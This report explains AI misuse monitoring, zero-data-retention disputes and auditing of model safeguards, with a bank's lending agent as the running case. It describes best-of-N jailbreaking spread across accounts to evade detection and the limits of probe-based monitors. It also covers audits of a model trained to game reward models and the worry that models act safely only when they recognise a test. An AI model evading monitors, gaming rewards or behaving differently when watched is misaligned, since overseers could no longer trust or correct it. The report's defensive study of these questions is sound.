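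Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student, but together they might indicate a planned attack.

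Repetition is another warning sign. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success:

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

If the attacker spreads the 300 prompts over 20 accounts, each account sends only 15, which might not look unusual on its own. A check across all 20 accounts would find 300 near-copies.

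One way to find near-copies is to compare texts by their shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words. A prompt of 100 words contains 98 three-word shingles. If an attacker changes one word in the middle, the old and new prompts still share 95 of their 101 distinct shingles, or 94%. Google Cloud lists "anonymized shingles" among the data it may create when it monitors some of its own frontier models.

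Larger campaigns can involve many sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The same kind of monitoring could reveal an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. It could also help a bank whose credentials have been stolen. If an account that normally processes loan applications on weekdays starts writing malware on a Sunday night, the host could warn the bank.

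All of these comparisons need some record of earlier requests. The 2026 dispute was about how much text the monitor has to retain, who stores it and who may read it.

### What the provider doesn't know

The provider has the text of a request but usually doesn't know its purpose. A fraud investigator at the bank might ask how people forge payslips, and so might a forger. The bank can tell them apart because it knows which employee asked and which case they were working on.

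The provider also lacks the facts of the case. It might process a draft refusal that cites $9,000 of credit card debt, but it can't check whether the debt belongs to the applicant. And it doesn't learn whether a loan officer overturned the draft, whether the bank paid out, or whether the applicant lost a house purchase because of the delay. The bank has to answer those questions from its own records.

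Ordinary business traffic can resemble an attack. The lending agent's requests all contain the same lending rules, so a monitor that checked only for near-copies would flag them. The monitor also has to check what changes between requests and whether earlier ones triggered a safeguard.

No single company sees every request. An attacker can put one question to Claude and the next to GPT. Even for one model, requests may be split among several companies. Anthropic, for example, can't compare Fable 5 requests on Bedrock with those on its own service, because the text of the Bedrock requests stays with AWS.

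### Verifying, approving and suspending customers

A provider can partly make up for not knowing the purpose of a request by finding out who the customer is. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model more broadly. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for customers who do legitimate security work. On Google's cloud, customers who use recent Opus and Sonnet models under that program must accept logging of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Google Cloud says this rule doesn't apply to other uses of the same models.

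The provider still has reason to monitor customers it has verified and approved, because a genuine security company may employ a criminal or lose its credentials.

If monitoring finds a possible violation, the host will usually ask the customer about it before suspending the account. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the customer's account. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left the bank, the email could go unanswered and the resulting suspension could stop the lending agent. The bank should direct these messages to a team on duty every day. On Google's cloud, a suspension can extend beyond the AI platform to other cloud services, which might include systems unrelated to lending.

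A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* attributes the request to a US government export control directive. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. AWS's current instructions again explain how to enable Fable 5, but no gateway setting could have kept it running when access was revoked. A bank that had moved its lending agent to Fable 5 in those three days would have needed another model immediately.

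### The dispute over logs, June to November 2026

Before June 2026, a business with zero data retention could use any Claude model on Bedrock without AWS or Anthropic keeping its text. Safety systems could check each request as it arrived, but couldn't compare it with past requests.

From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on every platform. Besides the reasons above, it cited espionage and data extortion campaigns, which may only become visible across many requests. The change affected organisations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic was already keeping other customers' data. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic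 deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026).

Bedrock customers also complained that to use the new models, they had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this text had stayed inside AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and model providers, and that without this neutrality it was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

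The setting also made Anthropic another company handling the customer's personal data, so regulated businesses had to amend contracts and update their supplier lists. Healthcare users asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before they can share patients' data with it. Farris warned European organisations that the retained text would be subject to US legal requests, and a practitioner in Germany called the requirement a "deal breaker".

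Farris also criticised the launch because the setting became available in the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. AWS recorded changes to the setting in a different event log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a customer's existing alarms would have missed an employee who switched sharing on.

Anthropic was keeping the data for safety checks and not to train its next model, as one Reddit user noted in defending the policy. That didn't help a hospital or a bank that had promised not to share the data at all. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

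AWS's current documentation describes "provider_data_share" as a legacy setting that no longer causes any sharing. Customers who want Fable 5 now choose "aws_review", which keeps storage and review inside AWS. This addresses the objection about data leaving AWS, but customers with a strict no-storage rule still can't use the model.

Google's position is less clear. Google Cloud still tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud. A bank on that platform should get a written answer about where its data will go before it sends any applications.

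In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular and might lose it business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI agreed that some serious risks only become visible over several interactions, but disagreed that its employees needed access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems would compare related requests while the text stayed in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would learn the type of a suspected problem but wouldn't be able to read the conversation.

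**September.** On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, and it responded to three of their concerns:

| Customers' objection | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| Automated monitoring has to meet their own regulatory standards | Alerts go to the customer, which decides how to review them |
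| A new company that stores their data means new contracts and notices to their own clients | The text can stay in the customer's existing cloud account, under its own keys |
| Only their own cleared staff may read some material, such as privileged legal documents | Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies Munish Kumar Sharma as Wells Fargo's security chief. He welcomed the division of work, in which the bank would keep its logs and keys and Anthropic would operate the detection.

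Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic therefore gave up stored data from some of its largest customers for several months, even though it had called such data essential in August. It presumably judged that established companies it knew posed less risk than its customers as a whole.

OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, and Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that the beta works on Anthropic's own platform, on both of AWS's Claude services and on Google's cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come.

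### How the new systems work

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* (2026), by a consulting firm, summarises OpenAI's guide for customers who set up Private Safety Processing. For a suspicious request on the bank's account, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A classifier refers the request for further monitoring, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and the answer.
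3. It writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry that gives the record's location, but no copy of the record.
4. An automated system compares the record with related ones.
5. If it finds a risk, the bank receives a full alert, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity.

How the first step selects requests could matter a great deal. Houze's example starts with a question that looks innocent, so a classifier might not refer it. Suppose an attack consists of ten such requests, the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling rule selects 5% of traffic. The chance that at least two of the ten are stored, so that the system could compare them, is only about 9%. OpenAI can raise that chance by referring borderline requests too, but it would then store more of its customers' text.

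Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic. When it detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer can collect from its cloud storage or load into its security software. The case contains no prompts or answers, so to find out what happened, the bank's analyst has to look up the text in the bank's storage and then use the gateway's log to find the employee and the loan file. This will be slow unless the gateway records the provider's identifier for every request.

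Customers can choose Anthropic's storage, key and review options separately. The rows for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards below assume that the customer has switched on all three:

| Arrangement | Stores the text | Holds the keys | Runs the detector | Gets the alert | May read the text | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 from Anthropic, standard terms | Anthropic | Anthropic, with customer keys as an option for some | Anthropic | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
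| Fable 5 on Bedrock, standard terms | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS staff | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from Anthropic | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer | Customer's staff | Customer; Anthropic can cut off access |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock | Customer | Customer | AWS | Customer | Customer's staff | Customer; AWS can cut off access |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer and OpenAI, if the customer adds its own key | OpenAI | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer's staff | Customer and OpenAI |
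| OpenAI, private retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | Customer, according to the August preview | OpenAI | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | Customer and OpenAI |

Storing the lending agent's requests would cost very little. A month of them comes to less than 2 GB of text, not counting images of payslips. Staff time is the larger expense, because somebody has to investigate each alert and protect a new store of applicants' financial records.

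### Exceptions to zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. With OpenAI's approval, a customer can keep its text out of these logs by choosing either zero data retention or "modified abuse monitoring". Modified abuse monitoring still allows features to store text if they depend on doing so, and zero data retention does not rule out all storage either.

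With either choice, OpenAI requires the customer to ensure that its users follow OpenAI's policies and to meet any legal duties to moderate and report content. If a loan officer used the bank's account to write fraudulent emails, the bank couldn't rely on OpenAI to find them in old logs and would need its own filter and records.

OpenAI can also withdraw the option for particular models and a particular customer by giving written notice, and it has two replacement arrangements. Under private retention, it keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. Under "safety retention", it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have employees read it, but only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A bank that has promised applicants that no AI company stores their data therefore needs a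 plan in case it receives such a notice.

OpenAI makes an exception under every arrangement for images that may show child sexual abuse. It keeps them for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

Other exceptions depend on the features a customer uses. OpenAI's batch-processing service stores data until the customer deletes it, even if the account has zero data retention. When a customer uses prompt caching, which saves money on repeated text, Anthropic temporarily stores limited metadata and hashes of the prompts (codes computed from the text). Anthropic's zero-retention promise also may not cover data that reaches other companies' websites during a web search.

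The same model can come with different logging rules on different clouds. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag. Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, unless the customer obtains an exemption. Both companies keep the data for up to 30 days.

On Bedrock, the bank can set an organisation-wide rule that stops employees from selecting any mode except zero retention. It should check every region it uses, because a setting in one doesn't carry over to another. It shouldn't rely on developers adding "store=false" to their requests, since AWS warns that data sent to some models may still be kept for safety review. If Fable 5, which requires storage, is useful for one project, the bank can allow storage for that project alone. This won't affect models that don't require storage, such as Opus 4.8.

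Eligible Bedrock customers have temporary zero data retention for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will apply its standard terms. The AWS page describes customer-owned storage as planned, but the November beta already includes Bedrock, so the bank should ask whether its account has access yet.

### What each side can check

A bank that uses one of the new systems can monitor some access directly. Its cloud storage can log who read each record and when, and its key service can log the same details for decryption. OpenAI says that in its general system for customer-held keys, one key encrypts the content and the customer's master key encrypts that key. OpenAI must then ask the customer's key service to decrypt the content key before it can read anything. If safety records work the same way, the bank could count these requests, investigate a sudden increase and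 cut off access by disabling the master key.

These logs don't cover the moment when the model answers. The provider or host needs the text in readable form to run the model, and the bank can't confirm from outside that nobody made a copy. Customer-held keys protect the record once it is stored.

The bank also can't tell how good the detector is. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit of its design. It also pointed out that a promise about employees doesn't cover software, since the company's program has to read the text to scan it. A month without alerts could mean that nobody misused the account or that the detector missed the misuse.

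The bank could get some evidence of how often the provider detects attacks by using a separate account to send 50 harmless sequences of requests that imitate known attacks. It should agree on the test with the provider first, because an unannounced one could lead to a suspension. If none of the sequences produced an alert, the true detection rate for such sequences would probably be below 6%. If 45 did, it would probably be between about 78% and 97%. Even a good result would be little evidence about attacks that the test didn't imitate.

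Attestation could show which detector program read the data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes protected hardware and remote attestation as stronger evidence than a written policy. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so someone would have to inspect the new version before the bank could trust it. The provider may not want to show the program to every customer, since an attacker could learn how to avoid it, but an outside auditor could inspect it for all of them.

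When the customer holds the logs, the provider can't prevent their deletion. OpenAI tells customers to keep safety records for 30 days, but a customer's administrator, or an attacker who had taken over the administrator's account, could delete them sooner. OpenAI could discover from its index that a record was missing, but it couldn't recover the text or tell whether the cause was a mistake or a cover-up. Encryption that detects changes would reveal an altered record but wouldn't prevent a deletion. OpenAI's remaining option would be to restrict the customer's access.

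A customer may also be the attacker. If a criminal group set up a company and used the model through it, an alert sent only to that company would warn the criminals. Anthropic limits this risk by offering its system only to eligible organisations. OpenAI limits it by also receiving the category and severity of each alert, but it then has to decide whether to suspend a customer without reading the conversation. A legitimate customer that wants to appeal can share the conversation with OpenAI.

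In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement in August as one about who keeps the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position two weeks later. Gogia also warned that zero data retention shifts investigation to the customer. A large bank has a security team for this, but a small lender may be worse off with an alert it can't investigate than with a provider that reads the flagged text.

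Court orders may complicate these arrangements. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Neither company has addressed whether a court hearing a lawsuit against the AI company could order the disclosure of safety logs held in a customer's storage.

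### Use limits in a military contract

In early 2026, the US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how a model may be used. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions in its contract, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in either but wouldn't let a supplier restrict lawful operations.

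Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the department's terms on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's public statement names three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that it could protect these limits better by combining contract terms with controls it runs itself. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, OpenAI would keep control of its safety training and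 classifiers, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. After critics objected that the surveillance terms relied too heavily on existing law, OpenAI added more explicit wording.

Anthropic told the court that once Claude was running in the department's classified systems, the company could not read users' prompts, change the model or shut it off. It could train the model to refuse some requests before delivery, but after that it depended on the contract. OpenAI's arrangement does let the provider keep monitoring use, but a classifier that reads a request to search a list of phone records cannot determine whose phones they are or whether a judge approved the search.

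## Judging safeguards inside the model

Claude keeps its trained refusals even in classified systems where Anthropic can't monitor its use. A bank that rents a model also gets the model's refusals, but can't inspect its internals to see how firm they are. The bank has to test them from outside or rely on someone with more access.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

To train a model to refuse requests, a provider collects examples the model should decline, has people or another model grade its answers, and adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. Providers also train models on written principles, such as the document Anthropic calls a constitution. A grader compares answers against a principle such as honesty, and training favours the better answer.

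Training a model to follow a principle gives it a tendency to do so, but nobody can look up the principle in the weights like a line of code. The gateway's payout rule refuses every payment to the wrong account, whereas a model trained not to help forge payslips will refuse most such requests but may comply if someone words one differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods are not robust enough for a provider to rely on refusals alone.

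Trained behaviour has an advantage over rules in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a loan applicant might write in a covering letter that he is thinking of suicide. No lending rule covers this, but a model trained on broad principles may still alert the loan officer.

Fine-tuning can weaken trained safeguards, so a bank that fine-tunes a model should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

### How a probe works

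A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations while the model is working and estimates something about the text, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest type is a linear probe:

$$\text{score}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token, usually thousands of numbers. The list $w$ has the same length and holds the probe's learned weights. The product $w\cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The number $b$, also learned, shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the shifted total into a score between 0 and 1.

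Suppose a model had only three activations per token. If $h$ is (2, −1, 0.5), $w$ is (1.5, 0.5, −1) and $b$ is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the score is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe would flag this token. To find $w$ and $b$, the provider runs the model on thousands of texts labelled harmful or harmless. It then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

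Only a party with access to the running model can use a probe, because $h$ exists in the memory of the machine that processes the request and the customer receives only text. Running the bank's loan files through an open-weight model wouldn't solve this, because the activations would show how a different model processed the files. AWS runs the Bedrock servers, so it is technically able to install a probe there. The bank could install one only if it ran a model from downloaded weights.

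A score from one token isn't enough to judge a whole prompt, but averaging the totals across all tokens before applying the sigmoid works badly for long prompts. Suppose each token in a 50-token harmful passage has a total of 4, and each token of harmless text has a total of −2. In a 100-token prompt containing the passage, the average is 1 and the score is 0.73. If the same passage is hidden in the bank's 9,400-token loan prompt, the average is about −1.97 and the score falls to 0.12. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short examples did not generalize to long inputs. They got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring short stretch of text.

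### Accuracy and cost

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a linear probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, or two for each of its 27 billion weights, so the probe adds less than 0.001%.

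Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that read the same prompts, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Combining the two gave the lowest error rate, although the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. Google has since used these findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini.

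More elaborate probes can also use earlier parts of a conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested one on Beam, a model with about 501 billion parameters from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has around 350,000 parameters and carries a running memory from each token to the next. The researchers split records of agents at work into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless records would trigger an alarm.

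| | Probe | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |

With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by 0.6%, provided it had an extra graphics processor to itself.

A language model supplied the labels, so 93.1% measures agreement with that model's judgement. The false alarm limit is also loose. In the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, these rates would produce 931 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so a provider would probably want a second check before blocking anyone.

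The two studies seem to disagree about determined attackers. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Attackers can't adapt to the probe in a replay, so the Beam estimate is probably optimistic. Alfano and colleagues also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, when a user reading along might already have most of the text.

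Probes can also respond to alarming words rather than harmful intent. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes stayed about as accurate when the researchers moved them from a base model to two models derived from it, but a threshold chosen on one set of prompts did not carry over to another. A provider's published false alarm rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on the bank's own traffic.

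### What more access buys an auditor

An auditor can check much more than the bank can if the provider allows it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to a model. A provider can share internal documents at any of these levels.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could add to an audit of the lending model |
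|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers | Paired applications, attempts to get past refusals |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Also token probabilities, reasoning traces or some activations | Small shifts in a decision, probes |
| Full use without a copy ("de facto white-box") | Any analysis, run on the provider's machines | Changes to the model's internal state, tests of fine-tuned versions |
| Full ("white-box") | The weights themselves | The same analyses without the provider's help |
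| Internal documents | Training data, test results, records of failures | Known problems and tests that the provider never ran |

Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the testing an auditor needs to do. Suppose that changing an applicant's neighbourhood lowers the chance of "approve" from 82% to 78%. By the formula used earlier for test prompts, an auditor who sees only the answers needs about 1,600 for each version to detect the difference reliably. An auditor who also sees the probabilities needs only one request for each version, provided the model answers in one word without reasoning first. A reasoning trace might also mention the neighbourhood, though traces often leave out what influenced an answer.

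With access to activations, the auditor could train a probe to detect the neighbourhood, but this would prove little, because the address is in the prompt and the model will have represented it somewhere whether or not it affected the decision. Concept erasure, one of the methods that Tlaie and Farrell describe, tests for that effect by removing the information about neighbourhood from the activations and checking whether the decision changes. For something as visible as an address, the bank can learn nearly as much by changing the application form, so internal access is more valuable when nobody knows what to change.

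### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) staged such a case by training a model to pursue a concealed aim. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting flaws it had learned about. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

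Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. They used the data, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not find it.

The experiment supports Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. But it doesn't show which part of the extra access mattered most. The training data included invented documents about the reward models' flaws, so a team that found those documents had a large clue without looking inside the model. And only one team worked without the extra access, so its failure could partly reflect its choice of methods.

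A later comparison was less favourable to internal access. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and gave an AI agent different sets of tools to find them. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones in which other models wrote varied prompts for the suspect model. Some tools that read the model's internals worked well alone but didn't help the agent. So an auditor with full access also needs methods that make use of it, and an inexpensive, varied set of prompts can reveal a lot. But prompts can reveal a behaviour only if one of them triggers it. If a model misbehaved only on loan files that contained a particular phrase, an auditor could send a million varied files without ever including that phrase.

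### Security objections and proposed answers

Providers have strong reasons to refuse full access, because a thief could run a copy of the weights without the providers' safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote audits are vulnerable to theft and tampering, including by foreign governments, and that insiders are also a risk.

They would prefer to bring the auditor to the provider's premises, although in March 2025 they considered this unfeasible for the time being. The alternatives include secure enclaves, confidentiality agreements and the third level in the table, where the auditor's programs run on the provider's machines and the weights stay there. The provider can also limit the size of the output. The weights of a model like Beam fill about a terabyte when stored at 16 bits each, while an audit that returns 10,000 test scores sends out about 40 kilobytes, so such a limit would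 make it very hard to smuggle out the model. The auditor would still need evidence that the provider ran the program on the right model and didn't alter the results. An attestation could supply some of that evidence.

Another problem with relying on documents is that a report on safeguards may contain information that helps attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason the company won't publish everything relevant to safety. On October 15, the company announced that it would give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and let METR publish its conclusions. Anthropic says such evaluators must be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they examine.

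The public still can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. A bank that reads the assessment has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

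### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review written with much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "low" as of July 2026. It had rated it "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary.

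Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from many of the remaining problems. The report also lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, much of the other evidence would be worthless.

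The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could not test the models or inspect activations as part of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither, and METR states that the publication process changed none of its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on the safeguards or the training. That makes the conclusion a poor guide to later models, because greater capability could remove the main reason for it even if Anthropic left every safeguard unchanged.

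The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Access to documents therefore changed their assessment, even though they never worked with the model directly.

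METR's other work on Anthropic's models shows what different levels of access allow. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mainly through the programming interface that customers use. The model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials. In November, METR used extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. These reviews addressed different questions, so they can't show how much each extra level of access helped.

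Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a problem even for an evaluator with full access. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks.

A provider can also overlook a failure in its own controls. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. The bank should therefore ask for the date and scope of any outside review, the model version it covered and the material the reviewers saw. None of METR's reviews covered whether Claude treats loan applicants fairly, so the bank needs its own test for that.

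### What the bank can learn from a test without failures

The bank could invent 3,000 loan applications, run them through the agent and count the drafts with a serious error, such as an invented debt. It should define a serious error before it starts. Suppose it finds none. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

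$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 20 failures a month among the bank's 20,000 applications.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows per month | Cost at 20 cents a case |
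|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | $60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | $600 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 | $12,000 |

These costs include only the request that drafts the decision. Someone also has to check the drafts, which will usually cost far more. If the checkers miss one error in five, the bound for 3,000 cases rises to 0.125%, or 25 failures a month. If they instead miss nothing but find one failure, it rises to about 0.16%, or 32 a month.

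The result holds only for the model version that the bank tested, which is another reason to check for unannounced changes.

The test cases must also resemble the real ones. Running 300 files ten times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases, because the model may handle the same file correctly every time. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, a realistic test of 3,000 cases contains only 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 fails, the failure rate in that group could still be about 5%. The bank receives about 400 such applications a month, so 20 of them could get a faulty draft. The bank should test extra cases from any group it is worried about. It also needs separate tests for attacks, since someone who hides an instruction in a payslip picks the wording most likely to work.

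Finally, the model must behave the same way when it isn't being tested. Invented applicants with names like "Test Person 14" could reveal the test. The bank can make the files realistic and send them through the normal gateway during working hours, but it can't be sure the model doesn't detect some other difference.

A passed test also doesn't show which safeguard worked. The host's filter may have stopped a bad answer that the model's training had let through, and the bank's own gateway may have stopped another. The bank can switch off its own filters in a test system to see what they contribute, but it can't switch off the host's.

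Loan officers could avoid the problem of recognisable tests by checking 50 real drafts each working day, chosen at random after the agent has written them. The model would have no sign that these applications differed from the rest. The bank would reach 3,000 cases in about three months, but if the provider updated the model in the second month, the bank would have to restart the count.

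## What regulators can require of each layer

The bank can ask its provider for test results or notice of an update, but the provider can decline. A regulator can order the provider to disclose this information, but the order achieves little if the provider doesn't have it or the regulator can't tell whether the disclosure is true.

### Four kinds of demand

A law can require a company to disclose information, such as a model's known weaknesses. It can require a specific control, such as having a person approve each payout. It can let officials examine a system themselves. Or it can hold the company responsible for an outcome, such as an unlawful refusal, and let the company choose its safeguards.

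| Demand | Provider | Host | Deployer | How an authority could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose information | Training data, test results, known flaws | Processing locations, flagged accounts | Uses, complaints, request logs | Compare records from two parties |
| Run a specified control | Refusal training, classifiers | Filters, account checks, suspension | Tool limits, text filters, human approval | Send test requests |
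| Give access | Model, weights, internal documents | Servers and their logs | Gateway, loan files, staff | Inspect and run its own tests |
| Answer for an outcome | Harm that spreads through many customers | Misuse that it should have stopped | Wrong or discriminatory decisions | Investigate the harm and measure results |

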